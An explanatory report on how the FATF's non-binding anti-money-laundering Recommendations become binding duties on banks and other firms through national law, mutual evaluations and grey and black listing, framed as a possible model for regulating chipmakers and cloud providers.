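# How non-binding FATF standards become binding on private firms, and whether chipmakers and cloud providers could be bound the same way

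## What the FATF is and how a non-binding standard can reach a bank

In almost every country, a bank clerk must establish who a new customer is before opening an account, usually from a passport or an identity card. The clerk follows instructions that the bank wrote because a national statute requires it to identify its customers. In most countries, that statute closely follows a recommendation of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The recommendation itself is not legally binding on either the bank or the state.

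Lawyers call rules of this kind soft law, meaning agreed international rules that create no legal obligation for the states that accept them. A treaty, the more familiar instrument, is a written agreement that international law makes binding on the states that join it. A treaty usually also needs a national law before it applies to a bank or any other firm. Governments that want common rules for chipmakers and cloud companies, which supply the computing power used to train and run AI, could try either instrument.

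### The duties of a bank

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful income. A drug dealer who moves cash through bank accounts, companies and investments, preferably in more than one country, can end up with a house or shares that have no obvious link to the drugs. Nobody knows precisely how much money is laundered. *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), FATF's history of its first thirty years, quotes a 1998 speech in which Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave 2 to 5 per cent of world output as the probable consensus range.

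Bank staff handle such payments long before the police hear of them, so governments require banks to identify customers, keep records and report suspicions. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide for private firms, traces these basic duties to Recommendations 10, 11 and 20.

The duty to identify is called customer due diligence. The bank must identify the customer and the person behind it, and understand what the business relationship is for. If the customer is a company, the bank has to find out which human being owns or controls it. Recommendation 10 also prohibits anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names. Under Recommendation 11, the bank keeps its transaction records for at least five years so that it can quickly answer requests from the authorities. Under Recommendation 20, if it suspects that a transaction is related to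 money laundering or terrorist financing, it files a report with the country's financial intelligence unit, the national agency that analyses such reports.

Each duty would be much less useful without the others. A report about a suspicious payment does not help an investigator if the account is in a false name, and nobody can reconstruct a payment from three years ago if the bank threw away the record.

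As well as banks, the standard covers casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers, notaries, accountants and firms that set up trusts and companies for clients. More recently the FATF added crypto firms. In this report, a regulated firm is any private business on which national law places duties of the kind the standard describes.

### From drug money to weapons programmes

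The FATF began as a temporary response to the drug trade. According to the FATF history, the United Nations estimated the worldwide proceeds of drug trafficking at 300 billion dollars in 1987. Some countries had laws that let authorities pursue the money, but many did not, and the proceeds disappeared into the financial system as soon as they crossed a border. In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Paris with the President of the European Commission and created the task force. They invited eight more countries: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The FATF (1990) explained that this was to add expertise and bring in the views of countries that were particularly concerned about money laundering or had experience fighting it.

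The sixteen members split the work among three groups, which dealt with laundering methods, legal questions, and administrative and financial co-operation. Within a year they had agreed on forty Recommendations. These have been much revised since, and together with their interpretive notes they make up the FATF standard. In 1991 the members began to monitor how far each of them had carried out the Recommendations.

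The standard then grew well beyond drugs:

- In 1996 the FATF extended it from drug money to the proceeds of other serious crimes.
- In 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, it added a set of Special Recommendations on terrorist financing.
- In 2012 it added the financing of the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, which it had in mind chiefly because of Iran and North Korea.

Adding terrorist financing changed the task. Launderers hide where money came from, while a terrorist's backers may have earned the money honestly and hide where it is going. The sums can also be far smaller. The FATF history puts the cost of planning the attacks of 11 September at about 500,000 dollars. Yet governments gave the new task to the same banks and relied on the same basic duties.

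The task force was supposed to finish in 1990. Its members extended its mandate several times, and in April 2019 their ministers made it open-ended (Pavlidis 2021, *Financial Action Task Force and the Fight against Money Laundering*). They did not write a founding treaty, so the FATF still rests on political agreement among governments.

### Members, plenary and regional bodies

The FATF now has forty members. Thirty-eight are countries or territories (Hong Kong has its own seat, so the FATF prefers the word "jurisdictions"), and two are regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Russia joined in 2003, China in 2007 and India in 2010. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia were still observers when the ministers met in 2019 but have since become members. The FATF (2026) still lists Russia as a member but notes that it suspended Russia's membership on 24 February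 2023.

The plenary, the assembly of all members, makes the FATF's decisions and normally meets in February, June and October. It adopts and amends the standard, appoints the president, admits new members and decides which countries go on the FATF's public lists of deficient jurisdictions. It meets in private and decides by consensus, with an equal voice for each member. In its annual report for 2023–2024, the FATF (2025) called confidentiality essential to reaching agreement. By 2019, a plenary week brought together around 700 delegates, who worked through an average of 180 papers.

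The FATF's plenary can change the standard by agreement alone. In June 2026, it amended Recommendation 6 so that financial sanctions would not block humanitarian aid, according to the FATF's summary of the meeting (FATF, 2026). No national parliament had to ratify the change, as many would have had to do for a treaty amendment.

A small secretariat supports the plenary. It had three full-time employees at the start, fifty in 2019 and sixty-eight in mid-2024, some of them on loan from governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) provides the secretariat at its Paris headquarters, and the FATF's members pay for it through a separate budget. The secretariat is too small to inspect every country's banking laws, so nine regional bodies and officials lent by member governments do most of the expert work.

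Nine regional bodies apply the FATF standard to countries that are not FATF members. Namibia, for instance, belongs to the Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group, and Algeria to the Middle East and North Africa Financial Action Task Force. The other seven cover the Asia-Pacific region, the Caribbean, Latin America, Eurasia, West Africa, Central Africa and, under the Council of Europe, some European states. Some FATF members also belong to a regional body, which is why the FATF, the Asia-Pacific group and the Caribbean group produced the 2026 review of the United States together. Each regional body endorses the Recommendations and conducts mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries review one country's laws and practice using a common method. Through the FATF and these regional bodies, more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standard.

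Well over 160 of them therefore accept a text that they had no part in approving. The regional bodies are associate members of the FATF and take part in plenary discussions, but decisions rest on the consensus of the forty full members. Critics have long described the FATF as serving the few rich countries that drafted the first Recommendations. Pavlidis thinks this is unfair, because large countries such as China and India have since joined and because the FATF consults private firms. These points answer the charge that a handful of Western governments run the FATF, but they do little for a country such as Namibia, which is still not a member. The FATF has made some concessions to non-members. Jamaica and Nigeria now attend as guests in their own right, and in June 2026 the chairs of the regional bodies met for the first time in a new advisory group under the FATF president.

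### Soft law, treaties and statutes

FATF members' commitment to its standards is political rather than legal. The *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the founding text of today's FATF, commits member jurisdictions to "endorse and fully implement" the Recommendations and to undergo mutual evaluations, but paragraph 48 states that the Mandate "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." When a state breaks a treaty, it commits a wrong under international law, and the other parties can demand that it stop and repair the damage, in some cases before an international court. Ignoring a Recommendation gives no one a legal claim, though the state may still face political or economic consequences.

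In the year to June 2024, the FATF reviewed how far its own members had regulated accountants, lawyers, estate agents and providers of company services. It reported that seven members, which together produce more than half of the world's economic output, scored below 50 per cent for compliance. The FATF can publish and criticise these gaps as deficiencies under the Recommendations, whereas under a treaty with the same content they could have put the seven members in breach of international law.

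Legal scholars have some trouble classifying the FATF. The commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020* treats the previous mandate as formally non-binding. It also treats the mandate as a challenge to the usual notion of an international organisation, even though the FATF has the plenary, steering group and secretariat expected of such an organisation.

Two further terms belong to national law. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a more detailed rule that a ministry or a supervisory authority issues under powers that a statute gives it. Both bind the firms to which they apply. (The European Union uses "regulation" differently, for a Union law that applies directly in all its member states.)

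International law normally addresses states, not companies. States negotiate and ratify treaties and hold one another responsible for breaches. A bank cannot join such a treaty, and no international authority has a general power to inspect a bank, fine it or withdraw its licence. Those powers belong to the state where the bank does business, and under the principle of sovereignty other states may not send in their own inspectors without its consent. An international rule can therefore normally bind a bank only through each country's legislature and supervisors. Exceptions include international criminal law, which applies to individuals who commit war crimes, and certain treaty provisions that courts in some countries apply without waiting for a statute.

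FATF standards are soft law, but according to Pavlidis they become hard law when legislators build them into national or EU law, or when states write them into binding international law. The latter happened in March 2019, when the United Nations Security Council, whose resolutions can bind all UN members, adopted Resolution 2462. The FATF's president at the time wrote that the resolution had turned the FATF principle of criminalising every type of terrorist financing into binding international law. The duty still fell on states, which had to write the offence into their own criminal codes.

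### The four links

Four links connect the plenary in Paris with the clerk at the counter:

1. The text. The plenary agrees on what national law should require of banks and other firms. Governments get from it a common description of the laws they should have, in enough detail for outsiders to check.
2. Pressure on governments. Foreign experts evaluate each country and publish the result, and the FATF can place a country with serious gaps on its grey or black list. Ministers and legislators come away with a reason to act and a list of the gaps to close.
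3. National law. The legislature passes a statute, and ministries or supervisors add regulations. The bank now has a legal duty, with a penalty for breach.
4. The firm. The bank turns the duty into procedures, software and staff training. The clerk gets an instruction not to open the account until the customer has shown who they are.

FATF Recommendations gain legal force only through national law. A supervisor who fines a bank applies the statute, so if the legislature left out part of a Recommendation, the supervisor cannot punish a bank for ignoring that part. If the statute is stricter than the Recommendation, the bank cannot cite the Recommendation in its defence. The Institute for Financial Integrity notes that the FATF has no power to enforce its own rules, but that people often treat them as binding in practice. Pavlidis goes further and writes of a "quasi-hard-law status". Both descriptions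 concern how governments and firms behave and do not change the rules' legal status.

When evaluators visit a country, they usually interview managers and compliance officers from a sample of its banks and other regulated firms. Their answers can affect their government's rating.

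## How the Recommendations tell states what to require of firms

*The FATF Recommendations* (FATF, 2012) sets out the standard, which is addressed to governments and consists of the forty Recommendations, their interpretive notes and a glossary. The FATF plenary adopted the present version in February 2012 and last amended it in June 2026. Central banks, national delegations and regional bodies have translated it into Armenian, Mongolian, Pashto and other languages, but only the English and French versions are authoritative.

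### Sentences addressed to countries

The clerk's instruction to ask for a passport comes from Recommendation 10, which is addressed to countries rather than banks. It states that financial institutions "should be required to" carry out customer due diligence, meaning that each country should make a rule requiring it, and it describes what that rule should contain. Most of Recommendations 10 to 23, which deal with the duties of firms, follow the same pattern. Other Recommendations cover things that a state can do by itself, such as making money laundering a crime (Recommendation 3) or setting up a financial intelligence unit (Recommendation 29).

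The FATF glossary gives "should" the same meaning as "must" when assessors judge a country's compliance, so a government cannot excuse a gap by arguing that "should" is only advice. This definition applies to the assessment and creates no obligation in international law.

The Recommendations often describe a rule in enough detail for a legislator to copy it. Under Recommendation 10, a bank should have to carry out due diligence when it takes on a customer, handles a one-off transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros, makes certain wire transfers, suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, or doubts the identification data it holds. It should have to identify the customer and the beneficial owner (the FATF's term for the human being behind the customer), check the customer's identity against reliable, independent documents or data, and keep monitoring the account. A bank that cannot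 do these things should have to refuse the account or end the relationship, and should consider reporting the customer.

The glossary defines a financial institution as anyone who takes deposits, lends, transfers money or carries out certain other financial activities as a business, whether or not they call themselves a bank. Recommendations 22 and 23 extend many of the same duties to other trades, with limits. A casino has to identify customers whose transactions reach 3,000 dollars or euros. A lawyer has these duties when preparing or carrying out certain transactions for a client, such as buying property or managing money, but not when defending the client in court.

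The FATF accepts that countries have different legal systems and cannot all take identical measures, so each government may still decide which ministry drafts the rules, which agency supervises the banks and how to divide the duties among its statutes.

Small changes of wording can require a country to amend its law. In October 2016 the plenary replaced "funds" with "funds or other assets" throughout the note on the crime of terrorist financing, and added oil and other natural resources to the definition of that phrase. A country whose criminal code punished only gifts of money to terrorists fell short of the standard from that day, though its law had not changed. A year earlier, following a UN Security Council resolution, the plenary had made clear that the crime should also cover paying for a person's travel to another state for terrorist training.

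### When a duty needs a statute

A rule for banks might appear in a statute, a ministry's regulation, a central bank circular or an industry code of conduct, but the FATF does not accept all of these. Its note on the legal basis of requirements sets out which kinds of document are acceptable for each duty.

Three duties need a basis in law:

- the principle that financial institutions carry out customer due diligence (Recommendation 10);
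- the keeping of records on transactions and on the information gathered about customers (Recommendation 11);
- the prompt reporting of suspicions to the financial intelligence unit (Recommendation 20).

"Law" here means legislation issued or approved by a parliament or through an equivalent process under the country's constitution. It must impose mandatory requirements and carry sanctions for breach. Court decisions also count if they impose the requirement and bind the whole country.

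For every other duty on firms, a country may choose between law and what the FATF calls enforceable means, which are mandatory rules below the level of a statute, issued or approved by an authority and backed by sanctions. The same choice applies to the details of customer due diligence. A parliament can enact one section requiring banks to carry out due diligence and let the central bank specify which documents a clerk may accept.

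The note doesn't explain why it singles out these three duties, but a likely reason is that they limit customers' confidentiality. A bank that reports a customer discloses private information to the state, and in many countries a central bank circular could not override a statute on bank secrecy. Leaving the other duties to lower-level rules helps countries keep up with the FATF, which has changed its text in most years since 2012, because a supervisor can usually amend a circular much faster than a parliament can amend an act.

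### The tests for enforceable means

Recommendation 12, for example, covers politicians and other people in prominent public positions, who have unusual opportunities to take bribes. Under it, a bank should need a senior manager's approval before accepting a minister from a foreign government as a customer. It does not call for a statute, so a central bank could impose this duty in a circular. Assessors would then have to decide whether the circular counts as "enforceable means".

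They look at the verb. If the circular states that banks "shall" or "must" obtain approval, the wording counts as mandatory. If it states that banks "should" obtain approval, the country has to show that both the supervisor and the banks treat the step as required and that the banks actually take it. Phrases such as "are encouraged" or "should consider" create a presumption that the rule is not mandatory, and the country has the burden of proving otherwise. (The FATF is thus stricter with a central bank's "should" than with its own.)

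The wording affects whether a supervisor can punish a bank. Suppose a junior employee opens the minister's account without asking anyone. If the rule uses "shall", the supervisor needs to prove only that no senior manager approved the account. If it uses "are encouraged", the bank has broken no rule, because it can reply that it considered the encouragement and decided against it.

The circular must also be issued or approved by a competent authority, meaning a public body with responsibilities in this field. A bankers' association's code does not qualify until a public authority adopts or approves it, even if the code is strictly worded and members follow it closely. The same holds for a bar association's rulebook, because the FATF does not count professional bodies as competent authorities.

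Finally, a breach must lead to sanctions. The penalty may be in a different document from the duty, such as the banking act, as long as the link between them is clear. The country may even rely on a general offence, such as failing to keep proper systems and controls, as long as the supervisor can punish the missing approval without also proving that the bank endangered its depositors or was badly run in some unrelated way. Assessors also look for satisfactory evidence that the authorities have applied sanctions in practice.

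Under the note, firms should also understand that they face sanctions and what those sanctions could be. This is one reason for assessors to interview compliance officers as well as read the law. An officer who describes the circular as helpful guidance weakens the government's case that it is binding.

### Supervisors and penalties

A bank has little reason to fear a penalty if nobody checks its files. Under Recommendation 26, countries should regulate and supervise financial institutions, keep criminals and their associates from owning or managing them, and refuse to license shell banks. A shell bank has no physical presence in the country that licenses it and does not belong to a supervised group. Supervisors should examine higher-risk institutions more closely and may spend less time on the others.

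Under Recommendation 27, a supervisor should be able to inspect a bank, compel it to hand over any relevant information and impose penalties, up to restricting, suspending or withdrawing its licence.

Recommendation 28 covers the other trades. Casinos need a licence and a full supervisory regime. A country may monitor lawyers, accountants, estate agents and dealers in precious metals more lightly, and it may delegate this to a professional body, such as a bar association, if that body can make its members comply. This is a considerable concession, because a bar association depends on the lawyers it supervises.

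Under Recommendation 35, a country should have a range of "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" sanctions, whether criminal, civil or administrative, and should be able to apply them to directors and senior managers as well as to the firm. The FATF sets no amounts. It requires a range because a maximum fine of 50,000 euros would hardly dissuade a bank that earns millions from suspicious customers, while a supervisor that can only withdraw the licence will rarely do so for a minor breach such as a missing photocopy. In less clear cases, assessors have to use their judgement, and Recommendation 35 is much less exact than the five-year rule for records or the 15,000 threshold for one-off transactions.

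### From the text to a rating

Assessors need something more uniform than the forty Recommendations and their notes to compare countries. *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* distinguishes technical compliance, which is whether a country has the necessary laws, regulations and other legal instruments, from effectiveness, which is whether they produce results given the country's risks. The FATF began its current round of evaluations under the 2022 version in 2024 and last amended that version in June 2026. The regional bodies switch to the 2022 version as they finish their previous round.

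For technical compliance, the Methodology breaks each Recommendation into numbered criteria. Recommendation 10 has about twenty. Under Criterion 10.5, countries should require financial institutions to identify the beneficial owner and take reasonable steps to verify that person's identity, using information from a reliable source, until the institution is satisfied that it knows who the owner is.

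Assessors look through the country's rules for a provision that matches the criterion. They check that it covers every type of financial institution, applies to trusts as well as companies, and requires verification as well as a name. Because the criterion concerns a detail of due diligence, a regulation is enough if it meets the tests for enforceable means. The regulation must be in force by the end of the assessors' visit, so a bill still before parliament does not count.

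The United States failed on this criterion in 2016. American banks had to identify their customers, but they had to find the person behind a company only in limited cases, such as private banking accounts for foreign clients. The assessors visited early that year, before the US Treasury issued a regulation in May that required banks to identify anyone who owned 25 per cent or more of a corporate customer, as well as one person who controlled it. Banks had until May 2018 to comply. The regulation came too late for the evaluation, and the assessors rated the country partially compliant with Recommendation 10. In 2020, with the regulation in force, the FATF raised the rating to largely compliant.

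One criterion weighed heavily there because anonymous companies were a central money-laundering risk in the United States. Assessors judge how serious each shortcoming is for the particular country, rather than calculating the percentage of criteria met, so a missing rule on life insurance would matter little where few people buy it. They then give each Recommendation one of four ratings for technical compliance, or "not applicable" if, for example, the country has no businesses of the relevant kind. They rate effectiveness on a separate four-level scale.

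| Technical compliance | Shortcomings in the law | Effectiveness | Improvements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | Minor |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | Moderate |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Fundamental |

Assessors give a separate effectiveness rating for each of eleven "immediate outcomes", results that a working system ought to produce, rather than for each Recommendation. One outcome in the 2022 version is that supervisors oversee financial institutions properly and that the institutions apply the preventive measures and report suspicions. To judge it, assessors check whether banks actually find out who owns their corporate customers, how often supervisors inspect the banks, and what happens to banks that don't comply.

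A country can earn "compliant" on Recommendation 10 with a well-drafted regulation and still receive a low effectiveness rating if its banks accept whatever name a customer writes on the form. The FATF's evaluations emphasise effectiveness. Technical ratings are easier to reproduce, since two lawyers reading the same regulation should reach similar conclusions. Effectiveness ratings come closer to measuring whether the standard achieves its purpose, but they depend more on the assessors' judgement and on what the country can document.

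### Political commitment and legal duty

Although the criteria are this precise, a government that leaves one unmet breaks no international obligation. In the FATF's *Mandate* (2019), member states commit to implement the Recommendations and undergo evaluation. Paragraph 48 disclaims legal effect only for the Mandate, but that includes this commitment. The Mandate also has no ratification clause and names no court for disputes, as a treaty usually would. It makes the FATF accountable to its ministers, who make a political promise to "hold to account" jurisdictions that fail to implement the standard adequately.

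A lawyer might still argue that the Recommendations have become customary international law, which is unwritten law that arises from what states do and binds even states that have signed nothing. The lawyer could point out that more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standard, and that many have written large parts of it into their statutes over three decades. Few treaties have as much state practice behind them. In 2005 the UN Security Council also strongly urged all member states, in Resolution 1617, to implement the Recommendations.

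A widespread practice becomes customary international law only if states follow it in the belief that the law obliges them to, a condition lawyers call *opinio juris*. The International Court of Justice applied this condition in 1969, in a dispute between West Germany and its neighbours Denmark and the Netherlands over the North Sea bed. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that states had so often drawn the boundary at equal distance from each coast that the method had become law. The Court accepted that a number of states had used the method, but found no proof that they had felt legally bound to.

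The argument about the Recommendations fails on the same point, because states wrote the opposite belief into the Mandate itself. They used similar language in 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026) recorded on 9 April that all delegations had authorised the European Commission to sign the ministers' new declaration, which the notice called a "non-binding instrument". Eight days later in Washington, ministers reiterated their commitment to act together through the FATF, according to the FATF's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026). The Council's notice is modest evidence, because it concerned the declaration and not the forty Recommendations, but it is consistent with the Mandate.

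States also have other reasons to comply. A finance minister who tells parliament that a bill will keep the country off the grey list is giving an economic reason, but *opinio juris* requires a legal one. The Security Council "decides" when it means to bind states, but in Resolution 1617 it only "urged" them to implement the Recommendations, so the resolution does not provide a legal reason.

The standard as a whole is not law, but some of its content binds states through the UN Charter and other treaties. The Recommendations on financial sanctions follow Security Council resolutions, and in 2017 the plenary revised its note on sanctions against weapons programmes to match newer resolutions. A state that ignores those sanctions violates its duties under the Charter, which exist independently of the FATF. Several other Recommendations repeat duties from treaties that Recommendation 36 asks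 countries to join.

### Forty members and some 200 jurisdictions

Soft law does not need the consent of every country expected to follow it, which is why critics object to a small group of countries writing rules for some 200 jurisdictions. A country can decline to join a treaty it dislikes, but even countries outside the FATF face evaluation against its Recommendations, with published ratings.

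The FATF answers that outsiders take part before the plenary decides. Under the Mandate, it consults its members, the regional bodies, international financial institutions and the private sector when it develops standards, and it holds an annual forum with firms and civil society. The regional bodies may attend both open and closed plenary sessions and join the working groups that prepare the plenary's decisions. The *High-Level Principles* (FATF, 2016) add that the FATF, the regional bodies and the members of each should have access to one another's documents, including confidential ones. An official from Namibia can therefore read a draft Recommendation and object through the Eastern and Southern African body before the wording is final.

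These are real opportunities to influence the text, especially for countries with enough specialists to use them, but they do not amount to consent. The plenary decides by consensus, so any one of the forty members can hold up an amendment. Regional bodies and guests such as Jamaica and Nigeria have no part in that consensus. Guests can put their own case, while a regional body has to speak for many governments that may disagree with one another. The regional bodies also commit to endorse the Recommendations and the accompanying guidance "as determined by the FATF".

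The FATF's membership can affect the content of its rules. A requirement to verify identity from reliable documents is easy to meet where every adult has a passport or identity card, but where many people have neither, a cautious bank may turn them away. In February 2025 the FATF revised Recommendation 1 and several notes so that countries must allow and encourage simplified measures where the risk is lower. A bank can then open a basic account with lighter checks, but only after its government has changed the national rules to permit it.

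## How the FATF puts pressure on governments

The FATF cannot fine a government or take it to court, so it relies on published evaluations and on public lists that banks around the world consult. Its procedures for the current round of evaluations give "sufficient peer pressure and accountability" as one purpose of following up on the results (FATF, 2024).

### The evaluation

The current round of evaluations began in 2024 and should take six years, according to the FATF (2022). The plenary decides which countries go first. It looks mainly at how long ago a country was last evaluated, but also at its risks and the size of its economy and financial sector. The gap between evaluations should ideally be between five and eleven years. The plenary normally discusses two or three reports at a meeting. In June 2026 it adopted two, on Canada and Türkiye.

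A government in Canada's position first completes a questionnaire about its risks and the size and structure of its financial sector, and shows which of its laws meet each criterion. The submission on its laws is due about fifteen months before the plenary debate, so the deadline for a June 2026 debate was 1 March 2025. Assessors apply the Recommendations as they stood on that date, and the follow-up covers any later amendments.

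A country under evaluation has to prove that it complies with the FATF's standards. It must supply its laws in the original language and in the language of the evaluation, and assessors may ask for further documents and data. If the government misses its deadlines, the FATF president may write to the responsible minister, and the FATF may publicise the delay. The assessors can also finish the report with the information they have, so a government gains little by withholding evidence.

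Because Canada also belongs to the Asia-Pacific group, the FATF and that group evaluated it jointly. The secretariat contacts a country at least eight months before the on-site visit. During the visit, the evaluators question ministries, supervisors, police and private firms. The host country provides an office and must make sure nobody records the evaluators' private deliberations.

After the visit, the team drafts its report, with ratings for technical compliance and effectiveness. The country comments on the draft, and separate reviewers comment on its quality and its consistency with earlier reports. The aim is to settle most disagreements before the report reaches the plenary, where all members can debate the ratings still in dispute. Everything, including the country's answers, stays confidential until publication.

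After the plenary adopts the report, the FATF waits to publish it so that the regional bodies and other assessment organisations can object to serious errors or inconsistencies. The FATF planned to publish Canada's report in September or October 2026, three or four months after the debate. The chance to object is useful because officials who judge one government may later see that government's officials judge their own, which could tempt them to be lenient.

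The report comes with a roadmap of "key recommended actions", the reforms the country most needs to make its system effective. The country has three years to carry them out. If it fails, it automatically faces further measures, and the FATF may express its concerns publicly. Countries outside the FATF go through much the same process with their regional body. Under the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*, all assessment bodies should in principle use the same or similar procedures.

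### How poor ratings lead to a listing

The International Co-operation Review Group, an FATF committee, may review countries with very poor results, whether or not they are FATF members. Its regional joint groups analyse each country's progress and recommend what to do. The people in these groups are supposed to act as independent experts, without instructions from their governments. The plenary, whose delegates do take instructions from their governments, makes the final decision.

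The FATF added four countries to the grey list in 2026, all after evaluations under the previous round's rules. Under those rules, any one of these results sent a country to the review group:

- ratings of non-compliant or partially compliant on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations;
- either of those ratings on at least three of Recommendations 3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20;
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the eleven immediate outcomes, including at least two rated low;
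- low effectiveness on at least six of the eleven.

The six Recommendations in the second test cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, financial sanctions against terrorists, customer due diligence, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicions. The last three are the duties that need a basis in law. A country without adequate laws on these three would meet the test even if it complied fully with the other thirty-seven Recommendations.

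A country could also enter the review without poor ratings, for instance if it refused to take part in a regional body or if an FATF member nominated it.

In October 2024 the FATF changed how it chooses which countries to prioritize for active review (FATF, 2024). Among countries that meet the referral criteria, it now prioritizes FATF members, countries the World Bank classes as high-income (unless they have two or fewer banks), and countries whose financial sectors have more than 10 billion dollars in assets. It measures these assets by broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits.

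Countries that the United Nations classes as least developed do not get priority for review unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk. If one does enter the review, the FATF may give it two years to make progress before deciding whether to list it. The new criteria apply to the current round of evaluations, and the FATF thinks they could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

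These changes should help poor countries, which have few specialists to spare for an action plan and whose banks handle a small share of the world's money. They add less pressure on rich countries. A large financial centre gets priority only if its ratings are already poor enough for referral, and one with good ratings stays out of the review however much criminal money passes through it. *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) quotes Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, who similarly wanted the FATF to apply higher standards to the international financial centres that still handle illicit money.

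### Observation, action plan and removal

After a poor report, a country has an observation period, normally a year, to fix the worst problems before the FATF can list it. A joint group then reports on its progress, and if serious gaps remain, the FATF and the government agree on an action plan with deadlines. The country goes on the grey list when it makes what the FATF calls a high-level political commitment to carry out the plan.

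Kuwait's evaluators finished their report in June 2024, and the FATF put the country on the grey list in February 2026. In its grey-list statement of June 2026, the FATF (2026) repeated its finding that Kuwait had made significant progress on the "vast majority" of the recommended actions. Three items remained:

- teach estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones more about reporting suspicions;
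- make sure that the register of company owners is accurate, and penalise those who file false information;
- investigate and prosecute more money laundering that involves moving cash across the border.

Parliament could not have completed this list by passing a law. Kuwait has to show that its officials use the laws, and the same is true of most other action plans. Angola, for instance, has to demonstrate more money-laundering investigations and prosecutions. A government can promise these things, but it depends on its police and prosecutors to deliver them. (A quota of prosecutions would also be a strange thing to ask of independent courts, and the FATF does not set one.)

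Countries leave the grey list in two steps. In June 2026 the FATF decided that Monaco, on the list since June 2024, had substantially completed its plan. Among other reforms, Monaco had strengthened its financial intelligence unit, applied more penalties for breaches and seized more suspected criminal property. The FATF then called for an on-site visit to check that the reforms had begun to work and that the government still supported them. The FATF made the same finding about Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and removed all four countries in October.

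The FATF has fewer good options when a country keeps missing its deadlines. Haiti made its commitment in June 2021 and every deadline in its plan has since expired, yet the FATF recognises its efforts in a severe security crisis and simply encourages it to continue. The FATF has been tougher with Vietnam. According to FIN-FSA's *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, the FATF expressed significant concern about the country's slow progress in October 2026 and will consider further steps if there is no tangible improvement by the next plenary.

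### Grey and black lists

An FATF listing can have three different consequences. For a country on the grey list, the FATF asks other governments to consider its findings when they assess risk. It does not call for enhanced due diligence, which means extra checks on a customer, such as asking where the money came from and monitoring the account more closely. The FATF calls for these checks for all black-listed countries, and in the most serious cases it also calls for countermeasures, which restrict business with the country.

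The lists after the October 2026 plenary were:

| Status | What the FATF asks of other countries | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Take the findings into account; no call for enhanced checks | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |
| Black list with enhanced scrutiny | Enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk | Myanmar |
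| Black list with countermeasures | Enhanced due diligence and restrictions on business | Iran, North Korea |

The grey list shrank from twenty to eighteen jurisdictions during 2026. The FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February. In June it added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and removed Algeria and Namibia. In October it removed the four countries mentioned above. The black list did not change.

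The countermeasures against North Korea are close to a complete ban. The FATF calls on all countries to close the branches and subsidiaries of North Korean banks, limit business with North Korean persons, and end correspondent relationships with the country's banks. In a correspondent relationship, one bank holds an account for another and makes payments on its behalf. Without one, a bank has great difficulty sending money abroad.

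The FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran, such as restrictions on opening branches of financial institutions in or from the country. Iran has failed to complete most of its 2016 action plan. Among other things, the FATF objects to the broad reservations that Iran attached to the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing, and to how Iran applies the conventions at home. If Iran ratifies and implements both conventions in line with the FATF standard, the FATF will consider suspending the countermeasures. The FATF is thus using a non-binding standard to press a state to accept binding treaties. The plan remains incomplete after a decade, which suggests that this pressure has limits, at least on a government that already faces heavy sanctions and has other reasons to resist.

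### How banks abroad apply the pressure

The FATF needs other governments to give a listing practical effect. Under Recommendation 19, each country should require its financial institutions to apply enhanced due diligence to customers and transactions from any country for which the FATF calls for it. Each country should also be able to apply countermeasures, either when the FATF calls for them or on its own initiative. A country may impose these duties through enforceable means.

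The United Kingdom has built the FATF's black list into its money-laundering regulations. In its *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), HM Treasury explains that the regulations require enhanced checks on any customer established in a "FATF call for action country". They define this as any country on the black list, without naming the countries. The Treasury tells firms to consult the FATF's website because the list may change on the last day of each plenary. If the plenary added a country, British banks would have a new legal duty as soon as the list appeared, without a vote in Parliament.

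The rule covers a company that is incorporated in Myanmar or has its principal place of business there, and a person who lives there, but not someone who was born there but lives in London. It applies to existing customers as well as new ones. A British bank with a branch in a black-listed country must also make sure the branch applies equivalent checks.

The FATF's decision has this legal effect only because British ministers wrote the reference into the regulations, which they can change. Until 30 June 2026, British firms had to apply enhanced due diligence to grey-listed countries too, which was more than the FATF asked for. The government then limited the automatic duty to the black list. Firms must still apply extra checks wherever they find a high risk, including when a customer is from a grey-listed country.

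Other authorities use softer language. After the October plenary, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network told American financial institutions that they "should consider" the FATF's position on the listed countries when they review their obligations and policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). In its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026), the Securities Commission of The Bahamas "encouraged" firms to include the risks of grey-listed countries in their assessments, even though the FATF does not ask for enhanced due diligence. Such suggestions can still change what a bank does, because a bank that ignored them might have trouble explaining its risk assessment to an inspector.

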